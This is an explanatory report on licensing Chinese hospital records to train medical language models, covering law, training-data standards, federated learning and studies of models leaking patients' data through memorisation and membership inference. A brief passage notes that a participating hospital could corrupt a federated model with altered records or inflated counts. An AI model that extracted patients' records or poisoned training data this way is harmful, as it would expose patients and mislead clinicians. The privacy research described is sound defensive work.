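The government's main promise on licensing is in the national guidelines on AI in health care, which also set the 2027 and 2030 targets for its use in hospitals. The National Health Commission and four other agencies issued the guidelines as implementation opinions dated 20 October 2025. The agencies undertook to set up a management system for the authorised operation of clinical data, but gave no deadline. They also promised negative lists for data security and personal information, which normally list what is forbidden or restricted and allow more freedom for everything else. They want high-quality health datasets and trusted data spaces by 2027, but don't specify how many.

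The agencies also plan a national index that uses each person's identity number to link health information from all public and private institutions. If they build the index, a government platform will hold the most complete version of Gao Feng's history, and there will be a stronger case for licensing it through an operator than through 30 separate hospital contracts.

Progress since then has been faster on datasets than on rules. In June 2026 the National Data Administration issued a plan for industry datasets that runs through 2028. In July it told regions to work out detailed rules on rights, trading, revenue sharing and security for medical data, according to Securities Times' report on its meeting that month (2026). This suggests that detailed rules were still missing nine months after the opinions. In the national health plan for 2026 to 2030, the government supports medical datasets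 and trusted data spaces in key regions but does not mention authorised operation of clinical data.

By early December 2026, China appears to have published neither a national system for the authorised operation of clinical data nor a national negative list for health data. At the end of October, Ni was still asking for a negative list and some tolerance for honest mistakes, and said the industry fears unstable policy most. The provinces are filling part of the gap. Jiangsu has built 21 disease datasets and planned 15 more for 2026, and a trusted data space for health care is running in Suzhou.

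### The ban on selling patient information

These sales take place even though Chinese laws appear to forbid them. The 2013 version of China's medical records rules forbids hospitals and their staff to disclose patients' records for purposes other than care, teaching and research. Article 92 of the Basic Healthcare and Health Promotion Law, in force since 2020, forbids anyone to trade citizens' health information unlawfully, and Article 10 of the PIPL contains a similar ban for all personal information.

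The word "unlawfully" can be read in at least two ways. On one reading, a hospital may sell a record if it has met every other legal requirement, including the patient's separate consent. On a stricter reading, a public hospital may not sell information that patients gave in order to be treated. Hospitals mostly avoid the issue by saying that they do not sell patient records. Fujian Provincial Hospital, for example, says that its databases are more than a pile of cases and contain masked core information about a disease and its complications, prepared in compliance with privacy rules.

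This answer is sound if the data are anonymous, but not if they are only de-identified, which is how Caixin describes the Shandong histories. Journalists often use the two terms loosely, so Caixin's wording alone does not show that the sale was unlawful. But if the histories were de-identified in the legal sense, the hospital needed separate consent from each of more than 1,000 people with liver failure, some of whom had probably died.

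Hospitals that have sold data under Beijing's anonymisation rules are in a better position, but Chen Shuang, a lawyer quoted by Caixin, points out that the rules are local recommendations and that hospitals still face compliance risks. Li Dong, director of Tsinghua Changgung, says ethics review of such deals "must not be a formality". Xu Wen (2026) writes in *China's Hospitals Are Turning Patient Data Into a Cash Cow* that hospitals and regulators are inventing compliance standards as they go.

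The research exception in the medical records rules helps some buyers more than others. A drug company that studies how patients respond to treatment is clearly doing research. A developer that trains a diagnostic product can also call its early work research, but that claim weakens once the model is finished and the company uses the same records to improve it for paying customers.

### Whether patients share in the benefit

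Patients receive no payment in any of the reported deals. The 2022 policy encouraged officials to explore ways for individuals to share in the value of data, but Shanghai plans to divide the income among the hospital, the platform operator, the company that processes the data and the company that reuses them, with no share for patients.

At present prices, paying patients individually would make little sense. If the Shandong hospital had given them all its income from the data, each would have received less than 30 yuan, and finding them would probably have cost more than that. A hospital could instead spend the money on the ward that produced the data, or require the developer to sell it the finished tool at a lower price. Neither is a standard term in the reported deals.

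Some patients may benefit indirectly, because Shanghai's data have helped insurers design policies for people who already have lung cancer or a common women's cancer, whom ordinary policies often exclude. Since July 2026 the same platform has also run an underwriting service. Applicants agree to let a model analyse their medical records, and the insurer receives a health risk score. A healthy applicant may get a quicker decision. For Gao Feng, who recently had pneumonia and may have an old note about depression in his records, the score could lead to a higher premium or a refusal. Declining to share his records might also count against him.

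Hospitals could, at almost no cost, post the buyer, purpose, price and years covered for each dataset they license on their websites. Gao Feng could then see whether a dataset covered the period of his stay in March 2025 and ask what the hospital had done to hide his identity. Tongren and Tsinghua Changgung have not disclosed even the price.

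## Turning records into a trained model

After the hospital has masked Gao Feng's name and address, its ethics committee has approved the project, and a developer has signed a licence, the developer must turn the records of Gao's nine-day stay, and those of thousands of other patients, into text that a language model can learn from. Chinese rules on training data attach conditions to most of this work. A hospital can reduce some of the risk by keeping its records on its own computers and having the developer run the model there.

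### Which training rules apply

The binding text is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. A more detailed text, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), is a recommended national standard (GB/T 45652) issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), in force since 1 November 2025.

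The 2023 measures cover generative AI offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, research institutions and professional bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A hospital that trains a summarising tool for its own doctors therefore appears to be exempt, while a company whose app answers patients' questions is not. A tool that a company sells to 30 hospitals for their doctors is harder to classify. The PIPL applies regardless of the exemption, so all three developers still need a legal ground for using identifiable records.

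GB/T 45652 defines a public service the same way. Its companion, GB/T 45654, mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and supports their registration with regulators, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Alibaba, Baidu and Ant Group were among the drafters of GB/T 45652, but no hospital was. For medical data, GB/T 45652 mostly refers developers to health-sector rules.

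### Extraction

The developer first has to find each patient's data in the hospital's many separate systems and join them. *Lingdan-V2* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this step for a family of language models for traditional Chinese medicine. The records came from outpatient and inpatient systems, and each institution had its own database layout. The team converted the records to a common layout, gave each drug and diagnosis a single standard name, and removed or masked identifiers. It then joined laboratory values and notes into one chronological sequence per patient. For Gao Feng, the sequence would run from the fever through the X-ray and the first antibiotic to his discharge.

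Article 7 of the 2023 measures requires training data to come from lawful sources and, if the data includes personal information, requires consent or another ground in a law or administrative regulation. Under GB/T 45652, the developer must also record the name of the dataset and the organisation that supplied it, keep a legally valid contract or licence, and review the supplier's promises and supporting documents.

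The standard's consent rule accepts separate consent or another lawful ground for sensitive personal information, but evaluators using its checklist look only for a record of each person's separate authorisation. A hospital that relied on a legal duty could therefore satisfy the rule and still fail the evaluation. For fine-tuning data, the standard requires the person's authorisation for any personal information left after filtering and mentions no alternative.

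Another requirement disadvantages small hospitals. For each type of data, such as text in one language, every source must supply at least 1% of the total. For Hua and colleagues' pre-training corpus of 16.62 billion tokens, that would be about 166 million tokens per source, or some 330,000 notes if a note averages 500 tokens. A county hospital could probably take part only through a larger supplier, such as a city's authorised operator.

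### Cleaning and removing duplicates

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DPF-CM*, set out a data-processing framework for Chinese medical models that their employer, Ant Group, developed. They strip out web page code and delete texts that are too short, repeat themselves too much or contain too many special characters. They also delete texts with high perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises a language model:

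$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_t\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Huang and colleagues use perplexity to catch sentences that do not read fluently. This makes sense for website text, but doctors do not write ward notes to be fluent. A line such as "T 38.9, RLL creps, cont. abx" would have high perplexity under a model trained mostly on textbooks, so a developer who reused the same limit on hospital notes could delete many good ones.

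Both teams then remove duplicates with MinHash, a fast way to estimate how much two texts overlap. The software cuts each text into short overlapping strings and treats it as a set. The overlap between sets $A$ and $B$ is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Comparing every pair of notes in full would take too long, so the software assigns a random number to every possible string and keeps only the smallest number assigned to any string in each text. Two texts have the same smallest number with probability $J$, so repeating this with, say, 100 different random assignments gives a good estimate of $J$ from 100 numbers per text.

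Doctors often copy yesterday's ward-round note and change a line. If two of Gao Feng's notes have 200 strings each and share 180, their Jaccard similarity is $J = 180/220$, or about 0.82. A developer who deletes one note from every pair above 0.8 might lose the one that records a change to Gao's antibiotic. Deleting only the repeated passages is safer but takes more work.

GB/T 45652 also requires developers to filter all training data for illegal and harmful content and to reject any source with more than 5% such content. Before training, evaluators read at least 4,000 random items, of which at least 96% must pass, and run software over at least 10% of the data, of which at least 98% must pass. These thresholds suit internet text. In hospital records, a keyword filter might remove psychiatric notes that describe self-harm, and a model for psychiatric wards needs those notes.

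Developers must build software that recognises private information in text, but GB/T 45652 only recommends de-identifying what the software finds, and evaluators treat de-identification as optional. A developer with every patient's consent could therefore pass the evaluation without removing names from the notes.

Developers must also attach the supplier's name to each sample, keep training batches separate and label each batch. If Gao Feng withdrew his consent, the developer could find the batches that contained his notes, as long as a list still linked him to his research number. SAMR also requires developers to delete a person's information on request within a set time.

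### Making training examples

The cleaned sequences can serve as raw text for continued pre-training. For fine-tuning, the developer has to turn them into questions and answers. Hua and colleagues made three kinds of task from hospital records: supporting a clinical decision, filling in a missing diagnosis and summarising notes. For example, they could hide the word "pneumonia" in the record of Gao Feng's stay and ask for the diagnosis. Their fine-tuning set, which also includes public and machine-written material, has 7.73 million examples and 2.08 billion tokens.

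Huang and colleagues started from questions and answers on medical websites. Most lacked instructions telling the model what to do, so they had a language model write them. They showed the language model sample instructions ranked from worst to best so that it could continue the improvement. Their trained model scored between zero and seven points higher on five sets of exam questions than a model trained on the unprocessed data, and three medical graduate students preferred its answers in about 85% of single-question comparisons. This is good evidence that careful processing improves a model, but most of the dialogues came from public websites, so the results are not evidence about hospital records.

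Preparing hospital records for training can remove more than half of them. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) started with 19,800 patients treated at West China Second University Hospital in Chengdu from 2020 to 2022. After proofreading and cleaning, they had 8,201 records left, about 41%. They do not describe the patients they dropped. If those patients' files were incomplete because they had gone to another clinic, the model would have learned mainly from patients who stayed.

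Each remaining record became one example. The input had nine fields, including age, hormone levels, an ultrasound report and the medical history. The output had five decisions, including the type of treatment and the starting dose of the drug that stimulates the ovaries. The chosen model's medical training data was mainly in English, so ChatGPT-4o translated the notes into English. Because OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, is an American company, the translation may have sent the text out of China.

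### Labelling by doctors

Hospital records usually show what a doctor decided but not why, and developers often want the model to give reasons. Liu and colleagues had two senior specialists prepare the reasoning for six sample cases, then used a language model to write the reasoning for the other patients in the same style. At ten minutes each, the 8,201 cases would have taken one doctor nearly 1,400 hours, or about eight months of full-time work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may have introduced mistakes into the training data.

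Article 8 of the 2023 measures requires clear labelling rules, spot checks for accuracy and training for labellers. SAMR's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (GB/T 45674, 2025) adds requirements for labelling software, staff training and the allocation of tasks. For machine-written training data, GB/T 45652 requires the developer to record the provider, version and date of the service that wrote it, and to check for invented facts. Hospitals that already use AI to draft notes may find this hard, because a finished note rarely shows which sentences the doctor wrote.

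Good doctors may also prescribe different herbs for the same complaint, so a model rewarded for matching one doctor loses reward for not matching another. Hua and colleagues collected about 20,000 cases from more than 40 physicians. When they tried cases from 1, 5, 10 and 20 physicians, the model improved fastest with one and hardly improved with 10 or 20. For the last stage of training they kept only five physicians' cases, plus prescriptions from a sixth, so the finished tool will tend to reproduce those six doctors' habits wherever a hospital installs it.

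### How much the records helped

Hua and colleagues provide the most detailed figures. They started from Alibaba's open Qwen3 models in three sizes and continued pre-training on their 16.62 billion tokens, of which 10.42 billion came from patients' records. Fine-tuning followed. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes eight prescriptions for the same patient and software compares each with the doctor's. If a draft has $n_{\text{pred}}$ herbs, the doctor's prescription has $n_{\text{ref}}$, and $m$ of them match, the main part of the score is

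$$\frac{2m}{n_{\text{pred}} + n_{\text{ref}}}$$

This is the F1 score. A draft of 10 herbs that shares 7 with a doctor's 12 scores $14/22$, or 0.64, and one that shares 5 scores 0.45. Training then raises the probability of drafts that score above the average of the eight drafts and lowers the probability of the others.

The team tested the models on 4,348 private cases of digestive disease, with these F1 scores out of 100:

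| Model size | Original Qwen3 | After records and fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 30.7 | 33.7 | 52.7 |
| 8 billion parameters | 34.2 | 34.2 | 50.7 |
| 14 billion parameters | 33.3 | 35.1 | 52.8 |

Training on more than ten billion tokens of patient records and millions of fine-tuning examples raised the score by between zero and three points, while reinforcement learning on about 24,000 prescription cases with clear right answers raised it by between 16 and 19. The records may still have prepared the model for reinforcement learning. Hua and colleagues did not apply reinforcement learning to the original Qwen3, so their results do not show whether this happened.

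Much of the large gain also came from learning how long a prescription should be. Before the last stage, the 14-billion-parameter model listed roughly half as many herbs as the doctor, and afterwards it listed about as many. Recall rose from 27% to 55% while precision stayed at about 52%, so the added herbs were as accurate as the earlier ones. One specialist supplied the digestive prescriptions used for training. If the same specialist also wrote the test prescriptions, which Hua and colleagues do not specify, the score partly measures how well the model imitates one person.

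The team publishes the models but not the clinical data, which it describes as sensitive. It does not report an ethics approval or the number of patients and hospitals. Several of the researchers work for companies, including Tasly, a maker of Chinese medicines, but the team declares no competing interests.

Liu and colleagues are more open about approval and give the number of their ethics committee's decision. The hospital removed identifiers, including dates and places, before the researchers saw the records. They will share the data only on reasonable request. They never tested the model before training it on the records, so they cannot show how much the records improved it. As a crude comparison, the fine-tuned model was right 73.8% of the time when choosing among eleven treatments, while a program that always recommended standard in-vitro fertilisation would be right about 60% of the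 time, because that treatment accounted for 59.6% of the cases. When choosing among twelve drug regimens, the model was right 63.7% of the time, but its average F1 score per regimen was under 8%, which suggests that it mostly chose the most common one.

Reinforcement learning raised the treatment score to 76.5%, a difference of about 22 patients in a test set of roughly 820. This gain may be overstated, because the team built its material for that stage from the model's answers on both the training and the test patients. Doctors who compared answers to 100 cases without knowing their origin chose the model without reinforcement learning as best in 51.2% of comparisons, against 26.2% for the model with it and 22.7% for the treatment plan in the patient's file. Developers who judge a medical model only by how often it matches the file could therefore release the version that doctors like less.

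The largest of these models is MedFound, with 176 billion parameters. *A generalist medical language model for disease diagnosis assistance* (2025) reports that MedFound was pre-trained on medical text and real clinical records, and that it outperformed other language models in eight specialties, including on rare diseases. The paper's summary does not name the hospitals or the language of the notes, so MedFound is weak evidence about Chinese records in particular. Anyone can download the model, but its download page restricts it to research and rules out commercial or clinical use.

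Older work also suggests that training for medical exams prepares a model well for diagnosing real patients. *Master clinical medical knowledge at certificated-doctor-level with deep learning model* (2018) tested Med3R, a Chinese program that had passed the national licensing exam for doctors, on 5,000 hospital records without further training. Med3R named the right disease in 92.04% of cases, about as well as human experts. The test was fairly easy, with 100 patients for each of 50 diseases, and training on hospital records could have raised the score by at most eight points.

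Some records do reach outsiders. *MedCD* (Ye Chen, 2025) describes a released dataset of 1.7 million entries from a Chinese tertiary hospital's records. If more hospitals released such datasets, researchers could compare two otherwise identical models, one trained with the records and one without, which the other studies don't do.

### Training inside one hospital

The simplest way for a hospital to avoid handing over copies of its records is to train the model itself. This no longer takes a large computer, as Liu and colleagues showed by training a model with eight billion parameters on a single A100, a graphics processor that Nvidia introduced in 2020. They went through about 6,560 training records ten times, four records at a time, which took about 16,400 small adjustments to the model.

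They kept the cost down with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition called an adapter. If one layer of the model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or 16.8 million, LoRA represents the change to it as the product of two smaller grids, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. The hospital then trains about 131,000 numbers for that layer, less than 1% of the original.

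Running the model after training also takes time. Answers were slow at Peking University Cancer Hospital and East Hospital, but a hospital with graphics processors can get them much faster.

A model trained on one hospital's records learns from that hospital's patients and its doctors' habits. Liu and colleagues warn that their "correct" answers reflect practice at a single centre, and that other clinics may choose different drugs and doses. Hospitals need another method if they want to train a broader model without pooling their records.

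### Federated learning

In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the same model on its own records and sends only the changed parameters to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the copies and sends the result back, and the hospitals repeat the cycle, often many times. Google researchers proposed the usual averaging rule in 2016. If hospital $k$ has $n_k$ records and its copy of the model has parameters $w_k$, the new shared model is

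$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k$$

Suppose hospital A has 30,000 notes and hospital B has 10,000. A's weight is $30{,}000/40{,}000 = 0.75$ and B's is 0.25. Take one parameter that starts the round at 0.20. Training on A's notes raises it to 0.24, while training on B's notes lowers it to 0.12. The coordinator computes

$$0.75 \times 0.24 + 0.25 \times 0.12 = 0.21$$

The shared parameter rises slightly, even though training on B's records lowered it twice as much as training on A's raised it. If B is a county hospital with older and poorer patients, the shared model will fit them less well than a model trained only on their records might. B can reduce the problem by training the shared model a little further on its own notes and keeping that version for its own use.

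The weights are justified because the average error over all 40,000 notes is 0.75 times A's average error plus 0.25 times B's. If each hospital takes only one training step per round, using all its notes, the averaged model is identical to one trained on the pooled notes. In practice, hospitals take many steps between rounds to reduce network traffic. Their copies of the model then diverge, especially if their patients differ, and the average can be worse than the pooled model.

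The result also depends on whether the hospitals weight by notes or by patients. If A's 30,000 notes come from 2,500 patients with 12 notes each, and B's 10,000 come from 10,000 patients with one each, weighting by patients would give A a weight of 0.2 and B a weight of 0.8. The parameter would fall to 0.144 instead of rising. Hospitals should agree on the unit before they start, because it largely determines whose patients the model serves best.

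The network traffic is manageable. A model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a hospital with a 100-megabit line would need about 21 minutes to send it and another 21 to receive it. An adapter 1% of that size takes about 13 seconds to send. In *Pub2FedIE* (2026), Yale researchers prepare the adapter on public biomedical text before the hospitals adapt it to their clinical notes. *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) also proposes adapting only a small part of the model across institutions. Equipment and staff are the bigger expense, since every participating hospital needs a graphics processor and somebody who can keep the training running.

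Chinese hospitals appear to have published little comparing federated language models with pooled ones, so it is uncertain how much accuracy federated training loses in practice. A convincing trial would train the same model on the same notes in three ways: separately at each hospital, federated across the hospitals, and pooled in a closed environment. It would report results for each hospital, because a good average could hide a poor result at one of them.

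### Secure hardware and trusted data spaces

Some processors can encrypt an area of memory so that even the computer's owner or administrator cannot read it. Before a hospital sends anything, the processor signs a digital fingerprint of the program in that area. The hospital releases the key to its records only if this fingerprint matches that of the program it approved. Several hospitals could use this method to pool their notes on a developer's machine without letting the developer see them.

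The fingerprint only identifies the running program, so someone at the hospital still has to read the program and judge what it will send out. The hospital also has to trust the chip's maker. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to infer protected data from side effects such as timing, and machines that already hold patients' notes need updates after each discovery.

A trusted data space combines computing with rules and human checks. The operator first checks who the developer is and what the project is for. The developer's program then runs on the records inside the space while the system logs its activity, and reviewers inspect anything before it leaves. In Shanghai's health data space, developers may take out scores, statistical reports and disease labels.

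An operator can avoid the problem by keeping the finished model inside the space, but hospitals elsewhere could then use it only by sending their patients' details to Shanghai. Shanghai's products so far serve insurers, which mostly need risk scores, so they are weak evidence of how well the arrangement would suit a developer of a language model for doctors.

### What these methods leave exposed

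These methods all limit who receives copies of the records, but none provides a legal basis for using them. A hospital that trains a model in-house on identifiable notes is processing sensitive personal information for a new purpose, so the PIPL's consent rules still apply. Model parameters and updates can also reveal information about the training records, even when the records never leave the hospital.

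Closed records make errors harder to find. GB/T 45652 requires developers to assess whether training data are truthful, and recommends that they look for records altered to corrupt the model. In federated learning the coordinator sees no notes, so each hospital has to check its own. A hospital with poor labels can damage the shared model without anyone else learning why. A hospital could also overstate how many notes it has. If B claimed 30,000 notes, both hospitals would have a weight of 0.5, and the parameter in the example would end at 0.18. Under Article 19 of the 2023 measures, providers must explain the sources and types of their training data to inspectors, but a coordinator could only repeat what the hospitals had reported.

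After training a model, developers can add protection against it revealing memorised text. Huang and colleagues split each of 100,000 training samples in two, gave their model the first half and compared its continuation with the second. In 1,812 cases the similarity exceeded 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they took as a sign that the model had memorised the text. They stored the model's internal representation of each of these samples with a harmless replacement. When a user's question is close to one of these samples, the system answers from the replacement.

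Average similarity for the 1,812 samples then fell to 0.58. Huang and colleagues call this a 27% cut in privacy leakage, but the 27% refers to a drop of about 0.27 on the similarity scale, and they do not report how many samples still revealed private information. Answers to ordinary medical questions were about as good as before. The method has two weaknesses for hospital records. The developer has to keep a database derived from the most sensitive samples, and the protection works only while the developer controls the service, because anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the lookup.

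## What a trained model can reveal about patients

A trained language model contains parameters and no patient files, but it can sometimes reproduce passages of its training text word for word, which researchers call memorisation. If a developer trains a model on the record of Gao Feng's nine-day stay, someone who can use the model may learn things about him without opening the hospital's archive.

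### Why models memorise some passages

Training reduces a model's penalty, $-\log p$, for giving the correct token a low probability $p$. General patterns are enough to reduce it for most of Gao's discharge summary, because after training on thousands of other notes the model already gives "lobe" a high probability after "right lower". They don't help predict his telephone number. A model that has learned only general patterns gives each digit a probability of about 1/10, so the total penalty for the last four digits is $4 \times \ln 10 \approx 9.2$. Training can reduce that penalty only by storing the digits in the model's parameters. The same is true of a rare surname or a granddaughter's wedding in Suzhou.

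Repetition also strengthens memorisation, because each copy of a passage adjusts the model's parameters in the same direction. Doctors who copy yesterday's note into today's produce many near-copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that a near-copy can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. Nine ward-round notes that mention the wedding in slightly different words could therefore have almost the same effect as seven identical copies.

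Some memorisation is useful, such as accurate recall of a treatment guideline. The trouble starts when the model recalls a particular patient.

### Repetition, membership and inference

One of three ways a model can expose Gao is by repeating a passage from his record. For example, if someone types the opening of a note, the model may continue with the rest.

A model can also reveal that Gao's record was in its training data, even if it never repeats any of the record's text. Models tend to predict text they trained on with slightly more confidence than similar new text, and membership inference uses this difference to estimate whether a given person's record was included. If the model was trained on all the patients of a city hospital, a positive result shows only that Gao was once a patient there. But if a developer trains a model only on patients treated for HIV at one clinic, and says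 so in the documentation, anyone who establishes that Gao's record was included learns that he has HIV. Tian and Ning warn of this risk for any model closely tied to one disease, treatment or group of patients, which would include a model trained only on the Shandong hospital's liver-failure histories.

Finally, a model can infer a condition that the patient never disclosed. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) examines EHRMamba2, a model that predicts the next codes in a patient's record. Given a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, the model predicted HIV in more than 30% of its continuations, which is medically reasonable. It also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations for a 48-year-old, although the prompt included little beyond a history of falls and a short emergency visit. To test whether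 such a prediction comes from memorization, the researchers change a personal detail such as age. If the prediction stays the same for people of similar ages, it probably reflects a general pattern.

Deleting Gao's record would not prevent this kind of inference, because the model learns the pattern from other patients. Tian and Ning argue that privacy rules focused on collecting, storing and disclosing information deal poorly with such inferences. An inferred diagnosis relates to an identified person, so it seems to fit the PIPL's definition of personal information, even when it is wrong.

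### How researchers score a membership test

To evaluate a test that predicts whether a record was in a model's training data, researchers run it on records from that data and similar records from outside it. The true-positive rate is the share of training records the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of outside records it flags. Researchers usually fix the false-positive rate at a low level, such as 1%.

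They also report the AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random training record above a random outside record, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUC near 0.5 can still hide serious harm to a few people. A test that identified 1% of the patients in the training data with certainty and guessed about the rest would have an AUC of only 0.505, but its true-positive rate at 1% false positives would be about 2%, twice the rate from guessing.

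*Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the data used to train a medical model could be identified. The model, Llemr, answers questions about patients' records, and its developers had fine-tuned it on MIMIC-IV, a large set of de-identified American hospital records. The test correctly flagged 146 of 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from the training data (1.46%) and wrongly flagged 100 of 10,000 pairs from outside it (1%). The AUC was 0.54, where 0.5 would be chance. Rewording the questions and answers made little difference.

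This is a weak signal. If an outsider screened 10,000 people of whom 100 were in the data, the test would correctly flag one or two people and wrongly flag 99. An employer who already thought there was a 20% chance that Gao attended the HIV clinic could raise that estimate to about 27% if the test flagged Gao. However, Nemecek and colleagues scored single pairs, and an outsider who combined many pairs about one patient might do better.

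### Models trained on notes with names left in

For *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Li, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open Meta model, on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health to diagnose patients. They then prompted it with the opening of each record and compared its continuation with the original. Given the first 50 tokens, the model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens in 2.3% of records. Given the first 500, it did so in 28%, but Llama-3-8B reached 7% without the fine-tuning, so not all of the 28% came from memorising patients' records.

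Software found 3,192 identifiers in the 10,000 outputs that also appeared in the source notes: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names of patients or doctors, and 79 locations. In return, the model's first guess at the diagnosis was right for 54.8% of patients, up from 48.6%.

Stopping training at the right time can limit how much a model copies from patient records without reducing its accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained a related medical model, its accuracy peaked on the seventh pass through the data. By the tenth pass, accuracy had fallen and the share of records with copied passages had risen from 7.5% to 11.6%.

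Most outsiders do not have the opening of a patient's note. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, therefore tested what an outsider could learn from more ordinary knowledge. They continued the pre-training of Qwen3.5-9B, an Alibaba model, on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients of American family doctors. They then prompted it with different facts about a patient and checked whether its output correctly showed any of six sensitive diagnoses. The last column compares the result with that for similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. All scores are AUCs:

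| What the outsider knows | Average of six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV | Average gain from training on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus name and some medicines | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

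The facts in the last row could all appear on an appointment reminder. With these facts, 95.9% of the outputs contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's own notes, often from several visits.

The scores for diagnoses should be discounted somewhat. They count only outputs that mention the diagnosis, about a third on average for abortion and HIV. Nearly half of the patients in the HIV test had HIV, compared with 1% in the training data, so a positive answer would be less reliable in ordinary use. The team also trained only on patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, to study the worst case. About 36% of the copied tokens were template phrases, such as lists of normal findings.

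### Models trained on de-identified codes

Models trained on coded records without names have leaked much less. Tonekaboni and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between EHRMamba2's behaviour on training patients and on others. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a small model on the codes of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. They added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record, so the model could predict the label better than chance only by memorising it. The AUC was 0.549 for training patients and 0.5, which is chance, for others. In a separate test on patients with depression, the best version of the model produced a depression diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for others.

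The team also deliberately overtrained a model on 1,000 patients, and it reproduced their labels almost perfectly. Small hospital datasets are generally riskier, according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), because models trained on them tend to fit individual patients too closely. The Shandong dataset, with just over 1,000 patients, is about the same size as the one used in the team's test.

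Differences in model capacity probably explain part of the gap between the two groups of studies. Ronaghi and colleagues' model had nine billion parameters for one billion tokens of notes, or about nine per token. Stibbe and colleagues' model had about one parameter for every six tokens.

### What removing identifiers first would change

Neither Li's team nor Ronaghi's trained a second model on cleaned notes, so it is unclear how much removing identifiers before training would help. Removing them would probably make the appointment-reminder test much less effective, since a model cannot link a name to a diagnosis if the name was not in its training data. Some cues would remain, such as visit dates, which the Peking Union method leaves in the text.

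Li and colleagues also read 200 outputs that overlapped strongly with the source notes. They found 30 identifiers that the detection software had missed, although 23 of these were only the patient's sex. They also found 98 sensitive details that fall outside the usual lists of identifiers, such as a history of drug or alcohol abuse, or a note that a daughter had supplied the medical history. De-identification software would leave most of these details in the training data.

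*Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026) notes that language models can use such leftover cues to infer personal attributes. It also shows that measured leakage depends on which model is used as the intruder and which answer choices the tester gives it, so a hospital should be wary of comparing scores from different studies.

### Duplicates, filters and limited access

Removing duplicates before training takes little compute, but Shilov and colleagues found that the usual techniques leave near-copies in place. A looser definition of a duplicate would catch more of them but would also delete more notes that contain something new.

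An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks names, numbers or long matches with the training text. It can miss a diagnosis that the model rewords. Like Ant Group's replacement system, the filter protects patients only while the developer controls the service.

Limiting access to a model reduces the number of people who can try to extract patient information from it. A service that returns only text also withholds the token probabilities that Nemecek and colleagues used for their test. But when a tool trained at one hospital runs in 30 others, staff at those hospitals can question it about patients they never treated.

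A hospital can also leave sensitive notes out of training and let the model look up a patient's file when a doctor needs it. The usual rules on access to records then apply.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Let $M$ be the training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible trained models,

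$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means the developer would get almost the same range of models with or without Gao's record. The term $\delta$ (delta) allows a small probability that the guarantee fails. According to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), developers usually set $\delta$ well below one divided by the number of people in the data.

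Epsilon also sets a ceiling on membership inference. The table ignores $\delta$, and its last column is for someone who starts out thinking it equally likely that Gao's record was or was not in the data:

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible true-positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest justified belief that Gao was in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88% |
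| 3 | 20% | 95% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

*DP-CARE*, a study of a mental health classifier, puts the usual range of $\varepsilon$ in health and text applications at 1 to 8, so some of these projects guarantee very little privacy. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* reports that researchers mostly choose the value from earlier papers or trial runs, with little clinical justification. Actual leakage is often far below the guaranteed limit. Llemr had no such protection, and its 1.46% is lower than the rate that $\varepsilon = 1$ would allow. But that figure describes one method of attack, while the guarantee covers every method and every patient.

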